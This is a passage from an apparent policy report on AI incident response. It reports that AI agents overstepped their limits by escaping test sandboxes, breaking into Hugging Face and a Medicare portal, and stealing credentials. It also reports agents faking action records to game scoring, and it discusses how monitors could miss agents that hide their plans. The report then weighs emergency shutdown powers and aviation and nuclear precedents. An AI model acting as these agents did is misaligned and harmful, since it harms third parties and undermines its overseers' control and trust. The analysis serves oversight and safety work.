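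OpenAI used the investigation's findings to improve its monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour. Its claim is therefore close to the replay test from the last section and has the same weakness. It doesn't show whether the monitor would have recognised the danger without those findings. A fairer test would use misbehaviour that the people who tuned the monitor had never seen, and would also count false alarms. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with the claim.

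This was also a fairly easy case for a monitor that reads reasoning. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked records of the agents' actions. The agents were trying to fool the scoring system, though, and in their reasoning they wrote openly about cheating. A future model that had learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning would be harder to catch.

An alert only helps if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's staff received one on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and decided to let the run continue. The company had also monitored the reasoning in many of its training runs before July, but had not turned the monitors on for these evaluations. It missed the attack because of an earlier judgement about which work was dangerous enough to monitor.

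### What OpenAI changed

For prevention, OpenAI is moving high-risk work into stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation, and is using its own models to look for gaps. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. The sandboxes work whatever the agents' goals, but the training has to carry over to situations unlike those it covered, which is harder to check.

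OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. That is a large effect for a measure that takes little effort, but OpenAI ran the experiment itself, afterwards, and on the same test that had gone wrong.

The main change to OpenAI's response is a rule about pausing flagged activity. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In OpenAI's account, a person has to order the pause, though CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) describes it as automatic. OpenAI was still building a system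 to end evaluations when nobody answers.

The rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the on-call staff could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would have had to show that the alert was false, and they couldn't have, because the agents were using the network in ways OpenAI had not allowed. But the rule would have applied only if the alert had been classed as one of the most severe. OpenAI was still writing its framework for classifying behaviour, so much of the rule's value depends on prior analysis that the company had not finished.

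The July events also suggest how fast the rule would need to be. If it had applied to the alert of 19 July, and staff had used the full half hour for the notification and another half hour for the decision, they would have paused the run by 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. On 11 July, however, the agents posted Hugging Face's stolen credentials to the message board 26 minutes after they first extracted secrets, so a pause half an hour after that theft would have come too late to keep the credentials from the other agents. The rule works best when the monitor raises the alarm at an earlier step, such as the first forbidden connection.

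OpenAI also stopped much of its own work. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the internal research model. By 26 August it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It used part of this time to attack its own defences, so this response made room for prior analysis. Its improved containment was still incomplete in September, when another gap in the network controls led to the 11-day halt, though OpenAI had apparently become readier to stop.

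### What the outside reviewers could check

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs. They confirmed much of what the agents had done and explored why. But the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation process, its planned remedies, the events in training before 26 June and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The reviewers also hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out. Their review therefore doesn't independently support the claim about paging, and it can't settle whether the decision of 27 June was reasonable.

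The three reviewers also had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and might have misled the reviewers without their noticing. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but METR says any removal important to its conclusions is noted there.

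METR wants more access for a full investigation of causes, including the ability to run every model involved and search its training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The reviewers could not run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. This was sensible containment, but it made it harder to learn why the model had behaved as it did. A developer could prepare by keeping a sealed environment in which outsiders can study a dangerous model.

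Some answers may come from elsewhere. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena.

### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, where it found three incidents in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The models mistook the real systems for part of a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. A test environment with no route to the internet would have made that mistake harmless. Axios notes that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

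OpenAI found another case when it reviewed past runs. In June its staff had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The model's sources included a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the model found a way in and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that a minister released to parliament.

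| Who broke in, and where | First break-in | Developer found it | Developer told the victim | Time to discovery | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Same day |
| OpenAI's agent, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic's models, three organisations | April (earliest) | By 24 July | 27 July | About 3 to 4 months | About 3 days |

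The longest delays came before anyone checked the records. Anthropic began reading its records on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, so evidence of the first had been available since April. Regular log reviews might have caught the incidents sooner, though a faster shutdown switch would not have, and such reviews are probably among the cheapest kinds of response capacity. Developers could not rely on the victims to raise the alarm, since two of the three organizations in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed the break-in, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

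Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500, according to its post as quoted by Willison (2026). If such runs occurred independently at that rate, a developer would need about 70,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing one. The real runs were not independent, since four of the six hit the same organisation, but the figure suggests that a trial of a few thousand runs could easily miss such behaviour. A monitor on every run could catch it each time it happens.

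The delay in telling Australia was largely OpenAI's choice. OpenAI says it meant to finish investigating and then send the agencies a full report, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It admits that it should have shared its first findings earlier. OpenAI's reporting framework, published in September, puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track", as Tom's Hardware explains in *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Security is a reason to delay public disclosure, but it is a poor reason to delay a private warning to the victim, whose system may still have the same hole.

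Services Australia, the victim, was also slow to respond. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day, and staff opened it about 35 hours later. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September, more than five days after the email arrived. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the break-in on 19 September. Better testing or monitoring at OpenAI would not have shortened these last delays, but a rehearsal with a mock warning might have exposed them.

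### What a handful of cases can support

A list of incidents includes the failures of prior hazard analysis but not its successes. When a developer withholds a model because of a test result, no break-in follows, so there is nothing to list. Incident response appears on the list whether it went well or badly. The 2026 record will therefore tend to make prior analysis look worse than it was, and a developer that shifted its budget from analysis to response because of that record alone could be making a mistake.

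The list is also short, and it leaves out any break-in that neither side has noticed. Most known cases arose in tests of hacking ability, often with some safeguards turned off so that the developer could see what the model could do. These cases give little guidance on how often a released product would do the same. Such tests are themselves a form of prior analysis, so a developer that runs more of them also needs stronger containment and more people watching.

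None of the known cases caused mass harm. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with its public models or datasets, and it responded by rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare incident "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Most of this damage was reversible, and the formula from the second section favours incident response when damage can be reversed. If the harm were one that spreads or kills, the same nine-day delay could make the formula favour prior hazard analysis instead.

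In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. That is a personal opinion that a few incidents can't confirm. If it is right, developers should not count on another mild failure to reveal which of their alarms nobody answers.

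## Could governments use emergency powers in time?

Nobody in government seems to have known at the time that OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. Any official who had known would have had to improvise, because Congress had passed no law for stopping a dangerous AI system. The US government had improvised against a different company two weeks earlier, and that case is the best evidence so far of how fast a government can shut down a frontier model.

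### The June 2026 export controls

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it shut off both models for everybody. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 am, so the government had taken a widely used product off the market in about seven hours.

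The letter gave no details or evidence of the danger. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, wrote that the order reportedly followed a report by Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that the White House was worried about China's access to Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic said Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software weaknesses and show how to exploit them. Anthropic also said that the weaknesses it had seen in a demonstration were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders had little other information.

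The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to both models the next day, about 19 days after losing it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

The order stopped much more than the danger required. Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive, so the department based its order on nationality, although a jailbreak works just as well for an American. If the law had given officials a choice of measures, they could have told Anthropic to block the technique or to limit security work to approved customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude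 Mythos 5* described it as an escalation in the use of export controls, so few companies are likely to have prepared for one like it.

It was also an easy test of speed, because Anthropic controlled the service, obeyed at once and knew which models to switch off. Its older models stayed available, so customers could use those instead.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the government order such shutdowns under rules written in advance. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The Secretary of Homeland Security would exercise the power through the director of CISA, the agency that ran the 2024 AI exercises.

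The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company if the company operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that offers its system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The department would revise both definitions every year.

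Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), adds throttling, or slowing a system down. But the bill only requires the department to consider mandating throttling and other milder measures, such as disabling a single capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These milder measures are close to the deployment corrections O'Brien and colleagues proposed. The June order suggests they should be compulsory, because an official can't order a narrow restriction that the company has never built.

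A covered incident is any of these events, if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
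- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by subverting a monitor or getting hold of its own weights (its trained parameters)

Only the second item requires any harm, so the bill would let the department act on some near misses, such as an agent caught hiding its actions from a monitor. But the fourth item is extremely broad. A model that cheats on a coding task is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, and models do this often. The main restraint is that the ordered action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

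Before giving an order, the Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company then has to carry out the order, keep the model's weights and records, and tell users how the order affects them. It has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but must obey in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

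The penalty for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, and for other violations up to $2 million. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a daily fine of $20 million would be ruinous. A company with a hundred times the revenue could pay the same fine with about 15% of its daily revenue, and might do so if it thought a shutdown would cost more. The department must also hold a hearing before it can fine anyone, though it can ask the Attorney General to go to court.

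None of this was law by early December. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, newly elected as House Democratic caucus chair, wanted it passed before the outgoing Congress ended in early January. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reported no clear consensus in Congress on which AI proposals could end up in final legislation. If the bill does not pass in time, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If it passes, the department will have 90 days to write the rules on shutdown capability, and during that time it could order a shutdown before companies were required to prepare for one.

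### Would it have applied to the Hugging Face break-in?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a structured test of hacking ability, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that nothing the agents did was a covered incident. The department's lawyers could answer that Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test. They could also argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had left it. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast lists the break-in as an open question for the sponsors.

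An exclusion for testing makes sense because testers deliberately try to get models to deceive monitors, and developers would have a motive to test less if every success were a reportable incident. The exclusion could still prevent this if it ended as soon as a test affected somebody else's computer.

The agents that reached the internet in May were in training, which does not clearly count as testing, so the bill might have covered those earlier, milder escapes even if it did not cover the attack.

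It is also uncertain whether the bill would have covered the models. Broadband Breakfast describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, and one of the two models in the attack was an internal research model. The bill's wording seems to apply this condition to the company rather than to each system, which would cover every expensive system OpenAI runs, but a court could read it either way. A company that sold nothing and kept a more dangerous model to itself would clearly fall outside the bill, at least until the department changed the definition.

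### How soon would the government have known?

The bill gives a company 15 days to report after it becomes aware of a covered incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes other laws and codes with shorter deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days after serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show that they comply with the AI Act in another way.

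The table applies three of these periods to last summer's events. It assumes the event in each row would have counted as reportable, which is doubtful for the first two.

| What OpenAI knew | 72 hours | Five days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: agents are scanning the research network and using a shared service to get through it | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: somebody has taken control of that service | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
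| 20 July: the agents hold Hugging Face credentials | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The agents first stole secrets from Hugging Face on 11 July. Under a 15-day limit, no report in the table would have been due before then, but under either of the shorter limits, a report on the June or July alert would have been. The definition of a reportable event matters at least as much as the time limit, because no deadline could have helped if the reporting period had started on 20 July, after the theft.

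The department could not have acted on Hugging Face's public disclosure of 16 July either, because nobody yet knew whose agents they were, and the department can't order an unknown company to shut down its model.

A deadline also never starts if a company doesn't look for incidents. Anthropic did not find its models' break-ins until it read its records in late July. The bill requires companies to be able to stop a model, but not to monitor it.

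The 15-day limit would have been more useful for the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, which OpenAI knew about by 12 August. If the break-in had counted as a covered incident, the department would have had a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI told the Australian agency. But the bill does not require the department to warn the victim, which needed to fix the security hole.

### What an order could still achieve

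Suppose OpenAI had sent a report by 8 July. The company's incident leaders did not know about the agents' message board, so an official would have read only that someone had taken over a server during a hacking test and that engineers had repaired it. Few officials would have ordered a halt on that evidence.

Even a well-informed official would have been too slow to prevent some of the damage. The agents shared Hugging Face's stolen credentials with one another 26 minutes after their first theft, while the June order took hours to carry out after the government had decided on it. The developer's own software or on-call staff must therefore be the first to stop the agents.

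A government would have more time to influence the restart. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from evaluations that OpenAI started after the restart on 7 July. An order to keep such runs paused until someone independent had checked the repairs might have prevented the attack, and it would not have needed to arrive within minutes. The bill would allow such an order if the takeover of the server counted as an incident, but it sets no conditions for restarting, so the department would have to invent them during the emergency.

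A more basic limit is that an incident must already have occurred. If a company's tests suggested that its next model could escape, but no covered incident had happened, the department could not use this power. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill from July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could then act before the harm, which is valuable if the harm can't be undone, but they would have to rely on a prediction, so this kind of power depends on prior hazard analysis. By 1 December, one of its two main authors was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without the other, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

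### Is the government ready to use such a power?

RAND, a research institute that often advises governments, examined emergencies in which people lose control of a general-purpose AI system. Its report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement among experts on the best warning signs. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Containment might fail if the system gained control over significant resources before anybody noticed.

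The four items in the AI Kill Switch Act provide a rough threshold. But the threshold of ten deaths is high and the one for unintended goals is very low, so much would still depend on the judgement of whoever is in charge at the time. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and that developers practise escalating a warning.

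In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked through three imagined emergencies to see how the US government could detect and respond to them. In the first, a company uses its own AI system to speed up AI research until the researchers can no longer follow what the system is doing. The system overtakes the best human scientists within days to months. Wasil and colleagues want the government to respond within 48 hours of the warning signs by halting the system's development, securing its weights and bringing AI and national security experts together.

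That plan starts when an emergency is detected, and much of their advice is about detecting one sooner. They propose interviewing researchers at the leading companies regularly, perhaps monthly, and setting up a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency. They also propose placing government auditors inside the companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An auditor at OpenAI could have heard about the message board in May from the team that saw it.

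In the second emergency, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model. Wasil and colleagues point out that nobody can "unrelease" weights, so they would focus most preparation for this case on prevention. An order to the developer would be useless after the theft, just as it is for an open-weight model. A government deciding where to build emergency powers could ask, for each danger on its list, whether an order would still help after the event.

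They also recommend a dedicated emergency unit, written plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills. Two years later the United States had some of this in place. CISA had its playbook and had helped to write the October practices. A new group in the House of Representatives planned to act as a rapid-response body and assess the causes of AI incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. But members of Congress cannot order a company to do anything, and CISA, which would run the shutdown regime, may not have enough staff for it. In November Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants the government to review powerful models before release, urged lawmakers to ensure the agency had enough staff, technology and money for its existing work of defending infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

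### Powers in Europe and China

In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act already lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. These measures deal with models on the market, so they suit a product with a dangerous flaw, such as the jailbreak Amazon reported, better than an agent escaping from a test inside a company's own network.

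China has included AI in its general system for emergencies. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025, a new national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as threats to monitor and prevent. Guidelines from a national standards committee apply these four phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. A company that adopts the guidelines would at least know in advance what response each level calls for, while the US bill leaves that decision to the Secretary.

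Zhang and colleagues think the Chinese system is still underdeveloped for catastrophes because its rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security. They would strengthen the first two phases by requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards at each threshold. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes. For the response phase, they suggest that companies cut off access to dangerous models, including for their own staff, and that computing providers cut off the hardware a runaway system needs. Cutting off the hardware would still work if the developer refused or could not comply, and the AI Kill Switch Act has no similar measure.

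Chinese regulators faced a small-scale case in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through companies and local governments. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. Regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. They could do this without recalling the software because the restrictions applied to the state's own organisations. Other governments could do the same with an open-weight model, but this would protect only the organisations that complied.

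### Objections to emergency powers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that an AI emergency could justify unusual measures, but fears that alarm about AI will lead officials to use them before any emergency exists. Its commentary is mainly about state governors. Many state laws define a disaster so broadly that almost any man-made threat to life or property qualifies, and let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. During the pandemic, Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, but only after governors had used these powers.

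Cato wants a verifiable trigger, such as a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved. A declaration should lapse within perhaps 14 days unless the legislature approves it, and should expire after a fixed period even if approved. The law should also list which powers apply to AI and leave out the most sweeping ones.

The AI Kill Switch Act lacks most of these limits. The Secretary consults two other members of the executive branch, not an independent body. Congress receives a report but has no vote. The list of measures is not exhaustive, and an order has no end date. Under Cato's 14-day rule, the June export controls would have lapsed on 26 June, four days before the government lifted them, unless Congress had voted to keep them.

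Cato argues that its reforms would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a crisis. That is true of the expiry date and the legislative vote, but more doubtful for the independent finding. The outside reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and could not establish everything they wanted to know. A legislature could avoid this delay by letting the official issue a short first order on their own judgement and requiring the independent finding before renewal.

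The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society about as fast as earlier technologies did, raise a broader objection in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from AI as Normal Technology. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that has not happened, falls on people not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. In their view, an intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

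They also doubt that such interventions work. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have taken decades of diplomacy and inspections, and could succeed only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that tried to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation would therefore need increasingly strict measures, from release controls to licences and limits on open-weight models, and would gain a few months at most. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on making society more resilient before the ability becomes common. They think governments neglect this because it requires ordinary policymaking to work better, whereas restrictions on a few AI companies are easier to justify.

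The June export controls had all three features they describe. Nobody had shown that the jailbreak had caused harm, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and the government acted by letter. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would come after an incident, fall on the company whose system caused it, and rest on a law that Congress had passed. The objection about wasted months is also much weaker here, since an order to stop an escaped agent is meant to end one event, not to keep a technology secret. The objection applies more to the FRONTIER Act's power, because officials could use it before anything had gone wrong.

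### Are powers written in advance narrower?

Supporters of a statute can answer both objections by pointing out that governments will act in an emergency with or without a suitable law. Without one, they will use whatever older power is available, and it will fit badly. Cato itself says the time to set the rules is before anybody is tempted to abuse them. Anthropic, the company affected by the June order, said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts".

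| | Export controls of June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for acting | A reported way around a model's safeguards | A covered incident that has occurred |
| Measure | Cut off all foreign nationals | Action proportionate to the incident |
| Explanation | A letter without details | A report to Congress on the incident and the order |
| How the company could respond | It negotiated for more than two weeks | It can petition within 48 hours, then go to court |
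| End | When the government chose, after 18 days | Not specified |

The bill is narrower in most of these respects. Homeland Security probably could not have used it in June, because a person tricking a model into finding software weaknesses is not one of the four kinds of incident it covers.

However, the bill adds a power without changing export controls, so the government could still send another letter like the one Anthropic received whenever the new law proved too narrow, as it might for an escape from a test. Congress could make the statute the only route, but then no official could act in a case its definitions missed. It would be safer to close the known gaps first, by covering tests that reach other people's computers and requiring a report within a day or two, while an incident is still going on. An expiry date on every order would then do more to prevent abuse than a narrow list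 of triggers, because legislators can choose a date without guessing what the next emergency will look like.

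## What do other hazardous fields show about the returns to each?

Officials who have the power to stop a dangerous system may still leave it running. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the aircraft's first fatal crash, in Indonesia in October 2018. About a month later, its staff estimated how many more crashes to expect, but the FAA let the aircraft fly until a second one crashed, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to FlightGlobal.

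### A forecast that obliged nobody to act

Flight-control software called MCAS played a key part in both crashes. In Indonesia, a faulty sensor led it to push the nose down to correct a steep angle that did not exist. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle such a failure. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the Democratic majority's staff, FAA staff estimated on 3 December that even with the directive, the fleet could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, with over 2,900 deaths, if the software was not fixed. A review board discussed the estimate on 11 December. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let flights continue. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes.

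The committee converts the estimate into one crash about every two years, but the estimate was for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and fewer than 400 were flying by March. If the risk is the same for every aircraft in every year, 15 crashes is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Some 350 aircraft flying until July would total a little over 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before the fix was roughly 2%. An official who did this calculation might have thought it tolerable to wait for the fix rather than ground the fleet.

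The 2% figure depends on the assumption that one pilot in a hundred would fail to react properly. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to the same failure in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance expects pilots to react in four seconds. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about the test. If one pilot in ten failed to react properly, the chance of a crash before July would have been closer to 20%.

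The FAA had the authority to ground the aircraft but no trigger that forced a decision. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, later told the committee that no number of accidents is acceptable, but using that standard as a trigger would ground every aircraft in the world. A usable trigger might have required the FAA to ground the fleet if the estimated chance of a fatal crash before the fix exceeded 1%, and to send the estimate to whoever could give the order. The 1% threshold is invented, but even the optimistic figure would have exceeded it. As it was, the FAA's top safety official told the committee he didn't know the details of the estimate, and the committee never learned which senior leaders had seen it.

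According to Aerospace America, the FAA said in its defence that it had believed the emergency directive was sufficient. That was a judgement about how well pilots would respond, and the staff's estimate already allowed for the directive. A panel of the National Academies of Sciences later examined the FAA's method of estimating such risks and made 13 recommendations. FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* lists too little training and expertise among the weaknesses. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. That must have made the estimate harder to learn from.

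Most of the fleet also lacked a working alert to tell pilots when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed. Several Boeing employees knew this, but the company kept delivering the aircraft without telling airlines or the FAA. Boeing and the FAA don't consider the alert critical to safety, but the committee thinks a working one could have warned the Indonesian crew, and then the maintenance staff, about the faulty sensor. For an AI developer, the comparable fault is a monitor that isn't running when everybody believes it is.

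### Equipment for an accident nobody predicted

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan was designed for a much smaller tsunami than the one that struck in March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and its emergency diesel generators started as they should. About 40 minutes later, the waves began to arrive and disabled all but one of the generators. Steam-driven and battery-powered systems kept cooling the three reactors that had been running for several hours, and in some cases more than a day, before those systems failed and the cores melted.

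A year later the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American plants to prepare for events worse than those they were designed for. The industry responded with FLEX (diverse and flexible coping strategies), a programme for an extended loss of AC power combined with the loss of the plant's normal way of removing heat. According to Nuclear Engineering International, operators first use the plant's installed equipment, then portable equipment on the site, and finally equipment from elsewhere. *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, describes the portable equipment as generators, pumps and other backup equipment with standard connection points. Two national centres, in Phoenix and Memphis, can deliver more within 24 hours, by military aircraft if necessary. The on-site equipment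 is essential because some cooling systems at Fukushima failed sooner than that.

FLEX grew out of work done after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Engineers could not predict which parts of a plant a crashing airliner would destroy, so they asked what operators would need to cool the fuel if none of the installed systems worked. This approach provides response capacity for hazards that nobody has foreseen, because it doesn't require a list of every possible cause.

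NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* (2016) estimates what the order cost, in 2013 dollars.

| Part of FLEX | Average one-time cost per site |
|---|---|
| Initial response with installed equipment | $4.2 million |
| Portable equipment on site, with its connections | $6.9 million |
| Equipment from off site | $2.0 million |
| Supporting functions | $2.3 million |
| Protection from external events, mainly storage buildings | $6.8 million |
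| Plans, procedures and training | $2.0 million |
| Total | About $24 million |

For the whole industry, this comes to about $1.6 billion, plus about $10 million a year. The present value of all costs is between $1.7 billion and $2.0 billion, depending on the discount rate.

Buying the portable equipment for the operating plants cost about $70 million, or roughly 4% of the one-time total. At boiling-water reactors, one of the two main types in the United States, storage buildings cost $140 million, and connection points and cabling at the control building wall cost another $110 million. An AI developer who budgets only for a shutdown switch may similarly underestimate the expense. Most of it is likely to be in connecting the switch to every system where a model might be running and protecting the switch from the failure it is meant to stop.

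It is harder to say whether FLEX was worth the money. If a meltdown in the United States would do $200 billion of damage (an invented figure), FLEX, at a cost of $2 billion, would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one meltdown anywhere in the country, over the remaining life of the plants, by one percentage point. This is hard to check because the events FLEX covers are so rare. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Preventing American Fukushima* (2016), a critical review by a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, found it difficult to assess the effect of the several billion dollars that the industry and the NRC had spent after Fukushima. That sum covers more than FLEX. NEI puts the industry's total for all post-Fukushima work at over $4 billion.

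The NRC combined FLEX with prior analysis. On the day it issued the order, it also asked operators to re-examine their earthquake and flood hazards with up-to-date methods, and it later required 20 sites to do a more detailed earthquake analysis. Operators had to show they could use FLEX during a severe flood. Otherwise, a plant might have stored its new pumps where a flood that disabled the old ones would reach them too. In 2016 NRC staff recommended a further rule, partly to adapt FLEX to the new hazard estimates, and put its one-time cost at about $128 million. This was less than a tenth of what FLEX had cost, so the rule would have been a cheap way to make sure the money spent on FLEX was not wasted.

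Response equipment can also be used outside emergencies. Idaho National Laboratory has studied using it in normal operation to reduce plants' running costs. This might also reveal which pumps don't work, although a pump in use elsewhere may be unavailable in an emergency.

### What a dollar of preparation saves

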